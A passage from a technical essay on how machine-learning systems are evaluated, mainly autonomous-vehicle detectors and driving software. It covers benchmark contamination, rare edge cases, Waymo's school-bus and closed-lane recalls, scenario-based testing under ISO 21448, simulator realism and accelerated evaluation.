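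Evaluators can detect contamination by checking whether a model can reproduce details of a test item that it could not have worked out. A model that fails to recite an item may still have trained on it, since training can improve a model's answer without making it memorize the item verbatim. Benchmark makers can also put a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, into their files so that developers can filter out any document that contains it. The filter will miss copies of the questions that omit the string.

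SWE-bench Verified is the best-documented case. It has 500 programming tasks from 12 open-source projects. In each task, the model receives a report of a real bug and the code from before it was fixed, and has to write a change that passes tests it can't see. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, after software engineers checked the tasks, and it became a standard measure of programming ability. In February 2026 the company stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons.

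One problem is that many of the tests were wrong. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models were responsible for the remaining failures. It had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the task never mentioned. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct repair that gave the function another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description.

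The other reason was contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from the software's release notes. OpenAI then had another model, GPT-5, question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task for up to 15 turns, adapting its approach to their replies. A separate model judged how much their replies revealed, and a further check made sure that GPT-5 had not given the answers away. All three models could reproduce the original repair or exact wording from the description for some tasks. In one case, Gemini did so when given only the task's identification number.

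These two faults make each other worse. The flawed tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark (82 of 500), so if models can't solve them without remembering the answers, a model with no such memory could score at most about 84%. The best models were already close to that. OpenAI concluded that further gains would increasingly have reflected which model remembered more. The questioning did not measure how many points contamination had added to any model's score, so nobody can subtract them. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page that tracks results on the benchmark, now marks it as flawed.

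### Private and refreshed tests

OpenAI at first recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. When it questioned models about the tasks, it found less contamination, and no model could recite a complete repair. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, reported that scores on the public part had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. But OpenAI also estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation. Although there was less contamination, the scoring was still unreliable, because some tests were again too strict and others were so lax that incomplete repairs passed.

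OpenAI now favours tests that experts write from scratch and keep private. For its GDPval benchmark, professionals write the tasks and trained reviewers grade the answers, which costs far more than collecting old repairs from the internet. Secrecy keeps the questions out of training data, but outsiders can't check a private test for mistakes, and developers can still adapt to it if they see their scores often enough. Replacing the questions regularly addresses both contamination and reuse but makes scores from different years harder to compare.

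A carmaker can refresh its tests more easily than the maker of a public benchmark, because its cars keep recording new drives. One engineer whom Babu and colleagues interviewed recommended a permanent evaluation set from places that are not in the training data. The team can compare successive detectors on this set, but the set gradually loses its independence if the team keeps using it to choose between them. For the final decision, the team can record a second set after it has finished building the detector and use it only once. This second set also needs routes that the detector has never seen, because new drives along the training routes would show the same streets.

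## Rare situations that a held-out test set misses

A second test set recorded on new routes and used only once is about as independent as a carmaker can make it, but it still contains only what happened while the cameras were running. The last of the six premises is that the test covers the rare situations in which the detector is likely to fail and a failure is likely to kill. If there are a great many kinds of rare situation, more data improves this coverage much more slowly than one might expect.

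### Corner cases and edge cases

In *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation*, Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) distinguish corner cases from edge cases, two terms that people often use interchangeably. A corner case is a combination of individually ordinary conditions, such as an icy road, a low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian in the roadway. An edge case is a rare situation that the system mishandles unless someone has designed for it, such as a unique road sign or an unexpected kind of animal on a highway. If a car handles ice, glare and traffic together without special design work, that combination is a corner case but not an edge case. Whether a situation is an edge case therefore depends on the system. For example, a light haze that drivers would hardly notice is an edge case for a detector that fails in it.

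The arrangement of ordinary objects can also create an edge case. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman describes a person with one hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and drive on. If the person is a construction worker holding the pole, the car has to wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Any good training set contains people, poles and stop signs, but it may not contain both arrangements.

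In this later essay, Koopman defines an edge case more broadly, as anything under-represented in the training data, however common it is on the road. His team once found that an early detector had trouble with people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data did not include rain or construction zones. A test set split at random from the same collection would also have contained few such people.

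Recordings of human driving also miss some situations that people avoid but an automated car might get into. Koopman and colleagues imagine an emergency-braking system that works badly on tight curves. If drivers habitually slow down there, the recordings will contain few emergencies on curves, and the weakness may show only when an automated car takes the same curves faster.

### A hundred kinds of surprise, or a hundred thousand

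Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, compares two systems that each meet a dangerous surprise once every million miles. One has 100 kinds of surprise and the other has 100,000, and within each system all kinds are equally common. Both then drive a billion test miles:

| | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between surprises of one kind | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
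| Surprises during the test | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Kinds met during the test | all, about 10 times each | about 1%, nearly all once |
| Distance between surprises after engineers fix every kind they met | unlimited, with luck | 1.01 million miles |

With 100 kinds of fault, the chance of missing any particular one is $e^{-10}$, or about 1 in 22,000. With 100,000 kinds, the engineers repair about 1,000, and the remaining 99,000 together cause a surprise every 1.01 million miles. Even if the engineers fixed each kind perfectly as soon as it appeared, the cars would need to drive about 69 billion miles to halve the rate of surprises. That is about 255 times as far as Waymo's cars had driven without a human driver by June 2026.

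A distribution has a heavy tail when it includes so many rare events that their combined probability is large. Koopman expects surprises in driving to follow this pattern, but nobody has counted the kinds that occur on real roads. There are probably some common ones worth fixing and many rare ones.

Koopman and colleagues use the aviation term "fly-fix-fly" for operating a system and repairing each problem as it comes up. This process can also stall because a repair may introduce a new fault, and unless engineers can rule this out by analysis, they have to start counting test miles again from zero. They must have diagnosed the failure correctly too, which is especially hard if the remedy is to retrain a network. Moving to a new city or season brings different edge cases.

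### Estimating how much is still unseen

Both of Koopman's systems have the same failure rate in the test, so the rate can't tell them apart. The number of repeats can. Suppose that kind $i$ occurs at an average rate of $\lambda_i$ per mile. In $T$ miles, the probability of never meeting it is $e^{-\lambda_i T}$, and the probability of meeting it exactly once is $\lambda_i T e^{-\lambda_i T}$. If $N_1$ is the number of kinds met exactly once, its expected value is

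$$\mathbb{E}[N_1] = \sum_i \lambda_i T e^{-\lambda_i T} = T \sum_i \lambda_i e^{-\lambda_i T}.$$

The last sum is the expected rate, per mile, at which kinds of event not seen in the test will occur afterwards. Engineers can therefore estimate that rate as $N_1/T$. If they have logged $n$ events, the chance that the next one is of a new kind is about $N_1/n$. This is the Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing.

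Suppose a team has logged 50 unusual objects on the road: 20 strips of tyre, 14 cardboard boxes, 9 ladders, 3 mattresses, a sofa, a canoe, a goat and a dustbin. Four kinds appear only once, so the chance that the next object is of a new kind is about 4/50, or 8%. The team can make this estimate without knowing how many kinds of object exist.

In Koopman's comparison, the system with 100 kinds of surprise would have practically none that appeared only once, so the estimate would be close to zero. The system with 100,000 kinds would have about 990 that appeared only once, so 99% of its next surprises would be new. A rate of 990 per billion miles is one new surprise every 1.01 million miles, which matches the distance in the table.

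The estimate depends on what the team counts as one kind. If the team logs the goat as "animal", a dog seen later does not count as new, although a detector may treat the two very differently. The estimate also gives a sofa the same weight as a child, covers only events that someone noticed, and assumes that future driving resembles past driving.

### Combinations and coverage measures

Most combinations of individually fairly common conditions are rare. If ice, a low sun and heavy traffic are each present for one pedestrian in 40, independently of one another, all three are present for one in 64,000. A test set with 40,000 pedestrians would have a 54% chance of including no pedestrian in all three conditions at once.

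Coverage measures are meant to expose such gaps by reporting how much of a list of conditions the test includes. Suppose that engineers describe a scene by ten properties, such as weather and road type, with five possible values each. Five well-chosen scenes can include every value, and a few dozen can include all 1,125 pairs of values from different properties. Including every combination of all ten properties would take $5^{10}$, or about 9.8 million, scenes. A test set with 100% pairwise coverage may therefore include fewer than one in 100,000 of these combinations, and it could easily miss the icy road with low sun and heavy traffic.

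A list also can't include a property nobody thought of. If the list for the stop-sign example has entries for people, poles and signs but none for whether the pole is fixed in the ground, one picture of a pedestrian at a street corner will cover all three entries, and the list won't show that the construction worker is missing from the test set.

Neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that respond strongly to at least one test image, does not require a list of conditions. But neurons can respond strongly even when the network's answer is wrong. If a detector confuses yellow raincoats with yellow road signs, the raincoats may activate only neurons that the signs have already activated, so a test set without raincoats would look complete by this measure.

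These coverage measures help find conditions that are missing from a test set. High coverage doesn't establish a low failure rate, because one example is enough to cover a condition but far too few to measure how often the detector fails in it.

### The curse of rarity

Rare situations are hard to learn from as well as hard to test. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022) describes the problem that most of the available data contain almost no information about the events that matter. It distinguishes this from the better-known curse of dimensionality, in which the number of possible combinations grows too fast for any dataset to cover.

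Their argument concerns the gradient, which tells the training algorithm how to adjust a network:

1. Each training example suggests an adjustment $X$, and the algorithm averages these over many examples.
2. Only a small share $\rho$ of the examples, the safety-critical ones, contribute to the average. The adjustments from ordinary examples cancel out in the long run, but in any finite sample they add noise.
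3. If the algorithm could set the ordinary adjustments to zero, it would get the same average in expectation, with less noise.
4. If ordinary adjustments are typically as large as critical ones, leaving them in multiplies the variance by at least $1/\rho$.

If one example in a million is critical, the variance is at least a million times larger, and the algorithm needs at least a million times as many examples for the same precision. Liu and Feng consider the assumption in the last step most plausible at the start of training. The increase is probably smaller later, once the network handles ordinary scenes well and those scenes lead to only slight adjustments.

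One remedy Liu and Feng propose is to train only on critical data, but someone first has to identify it. The data must include not just crashes but also near misses in which the car did the right thing. Much of a crash recording may be useless, because nothing critical happens until another driver makes a dangerous move.

In 2022, Liu and Feng considered rare situations the root cause of why self-driving cars were hard to make as safe as human drivers. Waymo's cars have since had far fewer serious crashes than human drivers in the same areas, so rare situations evidently did not prevent that improvement, though they may still explain which faults remain.

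### Events that hit a whole fleet at once

Test statistics usually treat failures as independent, but every car in a fleet may run the same software and meet the same event on the same day. Koopman and colleagues mention such events as clock changes, blizzards, wildfires, coordinated computer attacks, and the appearance of unusual-looking pedestrians on Halloween and Mardi Gras.

Suppose each of 4,000 cars fails in a certain way once in ten years. If the failures are independent, the fleet has about one failure a day, and engineers can correct the fault after the first few. If all 4,000 cars fail on the same Halloween, the average rate is the same, but engineers have no time to correct the fault. A test set drawn from ordinary evenings would miss the problem in both cases.

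### School buses

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car without a safety operator came out of a side street in Atlanta and reached a bus that was letting children off. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to the children, and down the other side. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened an investigation on 17 October. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA wrote that Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles in July and was adding about two million a week, and that similar earlier incidents were very likely.

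Waymo attributes the fault to a later change. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company explains that its cars are designed not to block priority vehicles, which include school buses. A software release on 20 August changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, the software could classify a car that had stopped for a bus as blocking it, and the car could drive on. The rule about priority vehicles was older, but Waymo says the behaviour appeared only with this release. If so, the first 100 million miles could not have revealed it. A held-out test of the component that recognises buses could also have missed it, because the cars were already stopping or had stopped for the buses.

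Waymo installed a correction between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 cases of Waymo vehicles illegally passing school buses by 24 November. That day, an NHTSA official emailed Waymo to ask whether it would stop driving at the times when children get on and off buses, as the district had requested (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo refused to suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). By mid-January the district's count had reached 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*.

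In one of the later incidents, the immediate cause was instead a remote assistant's wrong answer. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. The car prompted the assistant, who was in Michigan, to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal accident investigators, also reports that five other vehicles passed the bus.

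The Austin district also tried to help train the cars to stop. Koopman cites a March 2026 *Wired* article whose headline reports that this did not work. He speculates that end-to-end learning, in which a network learns the whole task of driving from data, makes it hard to tell which new examples would correct an unwanted behavior.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo cars to examine whether the 2025 correction was adequate. The query is not a finding that the correction failed. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo said the update was complete. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), which draws on the filing, notes that NHTSA has kept the total confidential. Waymo replied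 that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

Most incidents could fall after the correction even if the rate had dropped, because Waymo's faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the correction was complete, while the period afterwards lasted almost a year. The 12 citations came within about seven weeks. At that pace, four months of school after March would have brought nearly 30 more, so a record of none suggests a real improvement, provided that the authorities still issue citations as readily. But the January incidents show that the November update had not ended the violations, even if later changes helped.

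### Closed lanes and police officers

Something similar happened with Waymo's freeway driving. On 19 April 2026, five of its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Both are small examples of one fault affecting many cars on the same day. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo restricted freeway driving, improved how the cars recognise construction zones, and had the new software in every driverless car by 29 June.

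*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's driverless cars had eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, then three on 9 November. California banned the cars from its freeways, and Waymo suspended freeway trips nationwide. The company then recalled all 4,488 of its cars while still working on a lasting remedy. None of these closed-lane incidents caused a collision or an injury.

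Waymo filed another recall on the same day, for intersections where a person directs traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that this recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions, but then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had completed the update for this recall on 6 November.

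In another freeway incident, police were weaving slowly across all lanes to hold traffic back, and a Waymo car tried to overtake them. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, remembers being confused the first time he encountered such a roadblock, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police car. He expects developers to work through such situations "recall by recall". That may take a very long time if there are 100,000 kinds of them. People outside Waymo also can't tell how much the June update helped, because they don't know how many closed lanes its cars passed correctly.

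### Remote help and total harm

Developers don't have to foresee every situation if a car can ask a person for help. If Koopman's system with 100,000 kinds of surprise asks for help 90% of the time it is surprised, and the remote assistant resolves 95% of those cases, the distance between unresolved surprises rises from one million miles to 6.9 million. Fixing every fault found in a billion miles raised it only to 1.01 million.

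Koopman considers remote assistance essential for current robotaxis, but he sets four conditions. The car must detect when it needs help, which is difficult because learned components tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. The assistant must understand what is happening, perhaps including events before the call, and must have enough time and control to resolve it. The company must also keep the assistants' own mistakes rare. On 12 January the car requested help, and the assistant's mistake sent it past the bus. An event that affects a whole fleet, such as a power cut, could also make hundreds of cars request help at once.

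A more basic reply is that safety depends on total harm, so developers don't need to catch every case. Koopman agrees that the question is whether they can catch enough for the remaining risk to be acceptable. His own comparison supports this reply. From a billion miles with 1,000 surprises, developers would learn almost nothing about most of the 100,000 kinds of surprise, but they could estimate the combined rate to within about 6%. If that rate is low enough, the system may be safe even though 99% of its faults are still unknown. Waymo argues this way when it responds to news of its recalls by citing its low overall rate of injury crashes.

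The reply works best for a large fleet whose record already includes rare events in their natural proportions. A held-out test set is usually much too small for that, and even a fleet's crash statistics leave out dangerous behaviour that has not yet hurt anyone. For example, none of Waymo's 12 cited violations around school buses added to its crash count. By the usual calculation for a run without failures, those 12 violations rule out only a collision rate above about 22% per violation, at 95% confidence. Waymo's better reason to expect a much lower rate is that the sensors for detecting and avoiding people kept working as the cars drove past.

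## Scenario-based testing

In scenario-based testing, engineers describe a traffic situation, run many versions of it in a simulator or on a test track, and check how the automated car responds. This lets them test a dangerous situation without waiting for one to turn up in their recordings. Simulated crashes hurt nobody, and the team can repeat the same situation after every software update.

### From a description to a test

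Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, distinguish functional, logical and concrete scenarios, which describe a situation in increasing detail. For a car that cuts in ahead on a motorway, engineers would take these steps (the figures are invented):

1. They describe the situation in words, as a functional scenario: the automated car is driving in its lane, and a slower car moves in ahead of it from the next lane.
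2. They turn this into a logical scenario by choosing parameters and giving each a range. The automated car drives at 60 km/h. The other car drives at 20 to 50 km/h, crosses the lane marking 5 to 40 metres ahead, and takes 2 to 6 seconds to change lanes.
3. They pick one value from each range, which gives a concrete scenario: 40 km/h, 10 metres and 3 seconds.
4. They add the expected behaviour, here that the cars don't collide, and choose a simulator or a track.
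5. They run the test and compare what happened with what they expected.

Zenzic's *Consumer Safety Confidence Framework* (2022) describes a test in which the test car travels at 60 km/h and a slower car changes lanes at a set distance ahead. *On-Demand Scenario Generation for Testing Automated Driving Systems* (2025) uses a harder version with another car in the lane to the left, which makes swerving difficult.

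Engineers have to set the pass mark with care, because some cut-ins leave no time to avoid a crash. Suppose that the automated car starts braking half a second after the other car crosses the marking, and slows down at 6 m/s². If $\Delta v$ is the difference in speed, $t$ the delay and $a$ the braking, the smallest gap that avoids a collision is

$$\Delta v\,t + \frac{(\Delta v)^2}{2a}.$$

When a car cuts in at 40 km/h, the smallest gap at which braking can prevent a collision is 5.3 metres, so a collision from a gap of 10 metres is a failure of the system. At 20 km/h the smallest gap is 15.8 metres, so even a faultless system with these brakes would hit the other car from 10 metres.

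UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, deals with this by attaching conditions. According to the text on Lexploria, a legal research site, one condition for cut-ins is that the other car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. Where the regulation has no specific rule, the standard is how well "a competent and careful human driver" could minimise the risks.

An automated truck that avoids the car ahead may still fail a cut-in test. *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (Dietterich, 2025) lists four ways a cut-in can end badly for the truck: a collision at the front, rear or side, or driving off the road. A test that checks only for front collisions would pass a truck that brakes so hard that the vehicle behind runs into it.

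### Where scenarios come from

Crash records show which situations have hurt people, but they include only those that human drivers handled badly. Most drivers probably notice a car drifting towards the lane marking and slow down before it changes lanes, so there is no crash to record. An automated car that ignores the drift may brake too late. *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* warns that an automated car could handle every situation in the crash records perfectly and still fail often in common situations that people manage safely.

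Recordings of ordinary driving fill part of this gap. *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021), for example, takes concrete scenarios from highD, a collection of recorded motorway traffic, to match Regulation 157. Such recordings show the speeds and distances at which people cut in, but they contain few rare events. Simulation allows human-driven cars to collect much of the data, but it does not shorten the search for rare events, because people have to observe or imagine an event before they can simulate it.

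Experts can also write scenarios that nobody has recorded. Menzel and colleagues propose that they use a fixed vocabulary of road layouts, vehicles and manoeuvres. A team can combine these into many scenarios, but none will include anything outside the vocabulary.

Hazard analysis starts from what the car might do wrong, such as braking too late, and looks for situations where this would injure someone. According to *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018), ISO 26262 suggests techniques such as brainstorming, checklists and field studies. *Towards Efficient Hazard Identification in the Concept Phase of Driverless Vehicle Development* (2020) points out that a driverless vehicle can probably malfunction in so many ways that experts would struggle to work through all the resulting scenarios.

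### Known and unknown hazards in ISO 21448

No combination of these sources is complete, and the standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction takes this into account. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), usually known as ISO 21448, divides scenarios into four areas:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

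A scenario is hazardous if it causes this particular system to behave dangerously, so a software update can move it from one area to another. One Waymo release caused cars that had stopped for a school bus to drive on. That scenario moved from area 1 to area 3, and then to area 2 once people noticed the problem.

*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) summarises the standard's requirements. Engineers explicitly evaluate the risk from area 2 and modify the system if that risk is too high. For area 3, they need both a testing strategy that finds unknown hazards and statistical evidence that the remaining risk is low enough. Tests of area 1 mainly confirm that the car still does what it did before.

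The size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, but one common scenario in area 3 can be more dangerous than a thousand rare ones. Engineers also can't easily measure the size of area 3. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a literature review, notes that the standard lists 16 methods for evaluating residual risk but none for determining how many hazardous scenarios exist or how often they occur.

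*Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) explains that an unknown hazard can come from an unknown factor or from an unknown combination of known factors. Varying the parameters of a logical scenario can reveal hazardous combinations, such as a sudden cut-in on a wet road with the sun low, but not factors for which the scenario has no parameter.

### Staged scenarios compared with ordinary driving

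Whether staging scenarios finds faults faster than driving around depends on where the faults are. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) adapts an older model of software testing to compare the two.

Suppose a team has 100 types of scenario and can run 10,000 tests. The car has one fault, which causes a failure in 2% of cases of one type and in none of the others. If the team runs 100 tests of each type, the probability of missing the fault is $0.98^{100}$, or 13%. If it instead draws 10,000 scenarios at random from ordinary traffic, it has an 82% chance of missing the fault when the affected type makes up 0.1% of traffic, but is almost certain to find the fault when that type makes up 10%.

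If each of $n$ types gets the same number of tests, staged testing therefore does better in this model when the faulty type makes up less than $1/n$ of traffic. Zhao and colleagues conclude that neither method is always superior. They also warn against counting the faults found, citing a study of large IBM systems in which over 60% of the faults each caused a failure only once every 5,000 years on average. Repairing many such faults may improve safety less than repairing one that causes a failure every five years.

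### From passed scenarios to a failure rate

A list of passed scenarios is not enough to support a claim about risk. Engineers also need to know how often each type of scenario occurs in use, whether the results hold between the tested values, and whether the simulator matches reality. Zhao and colleagues calculate an overall failure rate by multiplying each type's failure rate by its share of the scenarios met in use and adding up the results.

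Suppose the car passes 1,000 cut-ins, with speeds and gaps drawn at random in the proportions found on the road. By the calculation for runs without failures, the engineers can be 97.5% confident that it fails in at most 0.37% of cut-ins. Suppose traffic data also show, with the same confidence, that cut-ins happen no more than once every 50 km. Multiplying the two bounds gives at most one failure in about 13,500 km. Each bound has up to a 2.5% chance of being wrong, and these chances add up, so the engineers can be at least 95% confident in the result. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of calculation, which appears in an annex to ISO 21448.

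One failure in 13,500 km is far too many. To claim no more than one failure per million km, the team needs about 74,000 cut-ins without a failure. Encountering that many on the road would take 3.7 million km of driving, which is more than the three million km without a cut-in failure that would support the claim directly. Splitting the calculation saves effort only because a simulator can run the cut-ins without the 50 km of driving between them.

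The calculation covers only cut-ins, and the sum cannot include unknown types of scenario. It fails if the engineers deliberately chose difficult cut-ins and did not weight the results to correct for this. It also requires frequency data. Reichenbächer and colleagues, two of whom work at Mercedes-Benz, are developing a method that recognises manoeuvres such as cut-ins in sensor records from customers' cars. They consider it an open question how best to represent the way the parameters vary together.

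Results also have to extend to values that nobody tested. If a car passes with gaps of 10 and 20 metres, the physics of braking suggests that it will pass with 15. A neural network need not behave so smoothly. Dietterich proposes checking how far its output $f$ departs from a straight line between two neighbouring examples $x_1$ and $x_2$:

$$\max_{0 \le \alpha \le 1}\;\big|\,f(\alpha x_1 + (1-\alpha)x_2) - \alpha f(x_1) - (1-\alpha) f(x_2)\,\big|.$$

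If this maximum is small, the network behaves predictably between the two examples. Blending two photographs pixel by pixel would be meaningless, so the examples have to differ in properties such as speed and distance. Dietterich suggests this as a thesis topic, but cautions that existing ways to compute the maximum may not scale.

### Simulated results compared with a test track

A simulator can show failures that would not happen in reality, which wastes engineers' time, or hide failures that would happen, which gives them false confidence.

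Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, measured both. They built a detailed digital copy of a test track in California and simulated a car turning right while a pedestrian crossed, hesitated and walked on. They varied when the pedestrian set off, how far the pedestrian walked before hesitating, and how long the hesitation lasted. They then repeated some of the safe and unsafe simulated cases on the real track with a real car and a dummy.

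Five of the eight runs expected to be unsafe (62.5%) were unsafe on the track, including one in which the car hit the dummy. Of the runs expected to be safe, 93.3% were. In one near miss, the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy, compared with 5.85 metres in the simulator.

The simulator was useful for choosing track tests, since 62.5% of the runs that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track, about nine times the rate for runs that were safe in simulation. It was much weaker evidence of a low failure rate, because that second rate was still about 7%, while the claim about cut-ins allows one failure in 20,000. These percentages come from a few hand-picked cases of one manoeuvre, so they don't estimate the error of simulators in general, and public roads are less orderly than a test track. The 62.5% is also based on only eight runs, and even if those were independent, the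 true rate could be anywhere from about 24% to 91%.

Later research has focused on making simulators more realistic. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 studies of the difference between simulation and reality, of which 76% tried to reduce it. Only 61 measured it in more than one way, such as in both the sensor data and the car's behaviour. More realistic images are not enough to establish that a car that passes a test in simulation would also pass it on the road.

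Zhao and colleagues suggest directly comparing failure rates on the road and in simulation. In their invented example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The team wants 95% confidence that the two rates differ by less than two percentage points, but reaches only 83%. After the team improves the simulator, the car has 58 near misses in 2,000 simulated runs (2.9%), and the comparison reaches the 95% target.

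This works for near misses, which are fairly common. A small road sample will usually contain no rare failures, so it will match any simulator that also produces none. Even when the failure rates in simulation and on the road are equal, the failures themselves may be quite different. Zhao and colleagues therefore also want evidence about the quality of the simulator's physical models.

*From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) notes, in its discussion of simulated rain, that how good a simulator must be depends on the task. A simulator that models braking well may be good enough to test how a car responds once it has detected another car cutting in, but useless for testing whether its camera detects that car in heavy rain.

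### Repairing the car until it passes

If developers run the same scenarios after every repair, the car will eventually pass them all. It is then free only of the faults those scenarios can find, and may still fail in situations that differ very slightly. *Missing Rare Events* calls this the "pesticide paradox". Reusing a held-out test set causes a similar problem, although the effect is often small. The effect is probably larger in scenario-based testing, because developers study each failure and change the car specifically to remove it.

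One response is to keep some scenarios hidden from the developers. A logical scenario makes this easy, because an independent tester can draw new speeds and gaps from the same ranges after each repair. A car that had only learned to cope with a gap of 10 metres would probably fail at 9 or 11. But the new tests are still cut-ins, so they don't show how the car handles kinds of situations that are missing from the suite.

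Software can also generate harder scenarios. *A Driver-Vehicle Model for ADS Scenario-based Testing* (2022) describes an evolutionary search, which uses the results of each round to choose more dangerous scenario values for the next. Dietterich gives the example of AdvSim, which starts from recorded traffic and changes how nearby vehicles accelerate and steer. It simulates what the car's laser sensor would then measure, runs the driving software, and keeps the change that makes the software perform worst.

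AdvSim increased collisions by 376%. When its developers retrained the driving software with the generated cases added, collisions fell to 17.7% of cases. That is still very high, but it does not estimate the collision rate on the road, because these cases are far more dangerous than normal traffic. AdvSim also changes only the movement of vehicles already present, so it could make a gentle cut-in aggressive but could not add a construction worker holding a stop sign.

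A lower score can be a good sign at this stage. When Sahu and Carlan added test images chosen to expose defects in a stop-sign recogniser and a railway-track detector, the measured performance of both fell because the tests had become better at finding faults.

### When to stop testing

A team can generate scenarios without limit, so it needs a rule for when to stop testing. An example in ISO 21448 applies the $3/p$ rule to distance, so the test ends after $3/p$ kilometres, where $p$ is the acceptable rate of dangerous events per kilometre. Betschinske and colleagues add that the car fails the test if a dangerous event occurs. Continuing the test until its results improved would give an unsafe car too many chances to pass.

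Rules for stopping a simulated search usually depend on whether the search is still finding anything. *Make Full Use of Testing Information* (2025) tries such a rule on a cut-in scenario with three parameters. After the first 500 tests, the program checked two indicators every 250 tests, and it stopped at 2,750. A comparison with a full grid of values showed that the search had just reached its target accuracy of 0.9. One of the indicators had passed 0.9 several times earlier, while the true accuracy was still low, so relying on it alone would have ended the search too early.

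*WM-Cov* (2026) proposes a rule for when to stop testing in learned simulators, in which a neural network generates the traffic. Testing may stop when recent runs have added little coverage and few new kinds of failure, the uncertainty about the failure rate is small, and failures caused by simulator glitches are rare.

When a search stops finding new failures, it may have found them all, or it may have exhausted what its parameters can express. Zhao and colleagues argue that the decision to stop should depend on how much risk the assessors will accept, which requires an estimate of the remaining risk. Betschinske and colleagues assessed ten ways to reduce road testing, including scenario-based testing, and found that none could fully replace road testing. They gave scenario-based testing middling marks for both threats to its validity and readiness for use. They describe their marks as subjective,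 and Continental, a car-parts supplier, helped fund the work.

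## Accelerated evaluation of rare failures

If a simulator samples dangerous situations only as often as they occur on the road, almost every run is uneventful. Accelerated evaluation can estimate a small failure rate from far fewer runs by making failures common in the simulation and then correcting for their increased frequency.

To see how slow plain simulation is, let $\mu$ be the probability that one run, perhaps a minute of simulated driving, ends in a crash. After $N$ independent runs, the standard error of the measured rate is $\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)/N}$. For this to be a fraction $\varepsilon$ of a small $\mu$, engineers need

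$$N \approx \frac{1}{\mu\,\varepsilon^2}$$

runs. If $\mu$ is one in a million and they want to know it to within 10%, they need 100 million runs, of which about 100 will end in a crash. The $3/p$ rule requires only three million, but it gives just an upper limit, and only if no run fails.

### Importance sampling

Let $q(x)$ be the probability of situation $x$ in use, as before, and let $p(x)$ be the probability with which the simulator draws it. Let $f(x)$ be 1 if the car crashes in that situation and 0 if it does not. Then

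$$\mu = \sum_x q(x)\,f(x) = \sum_x p(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,f(x).$$

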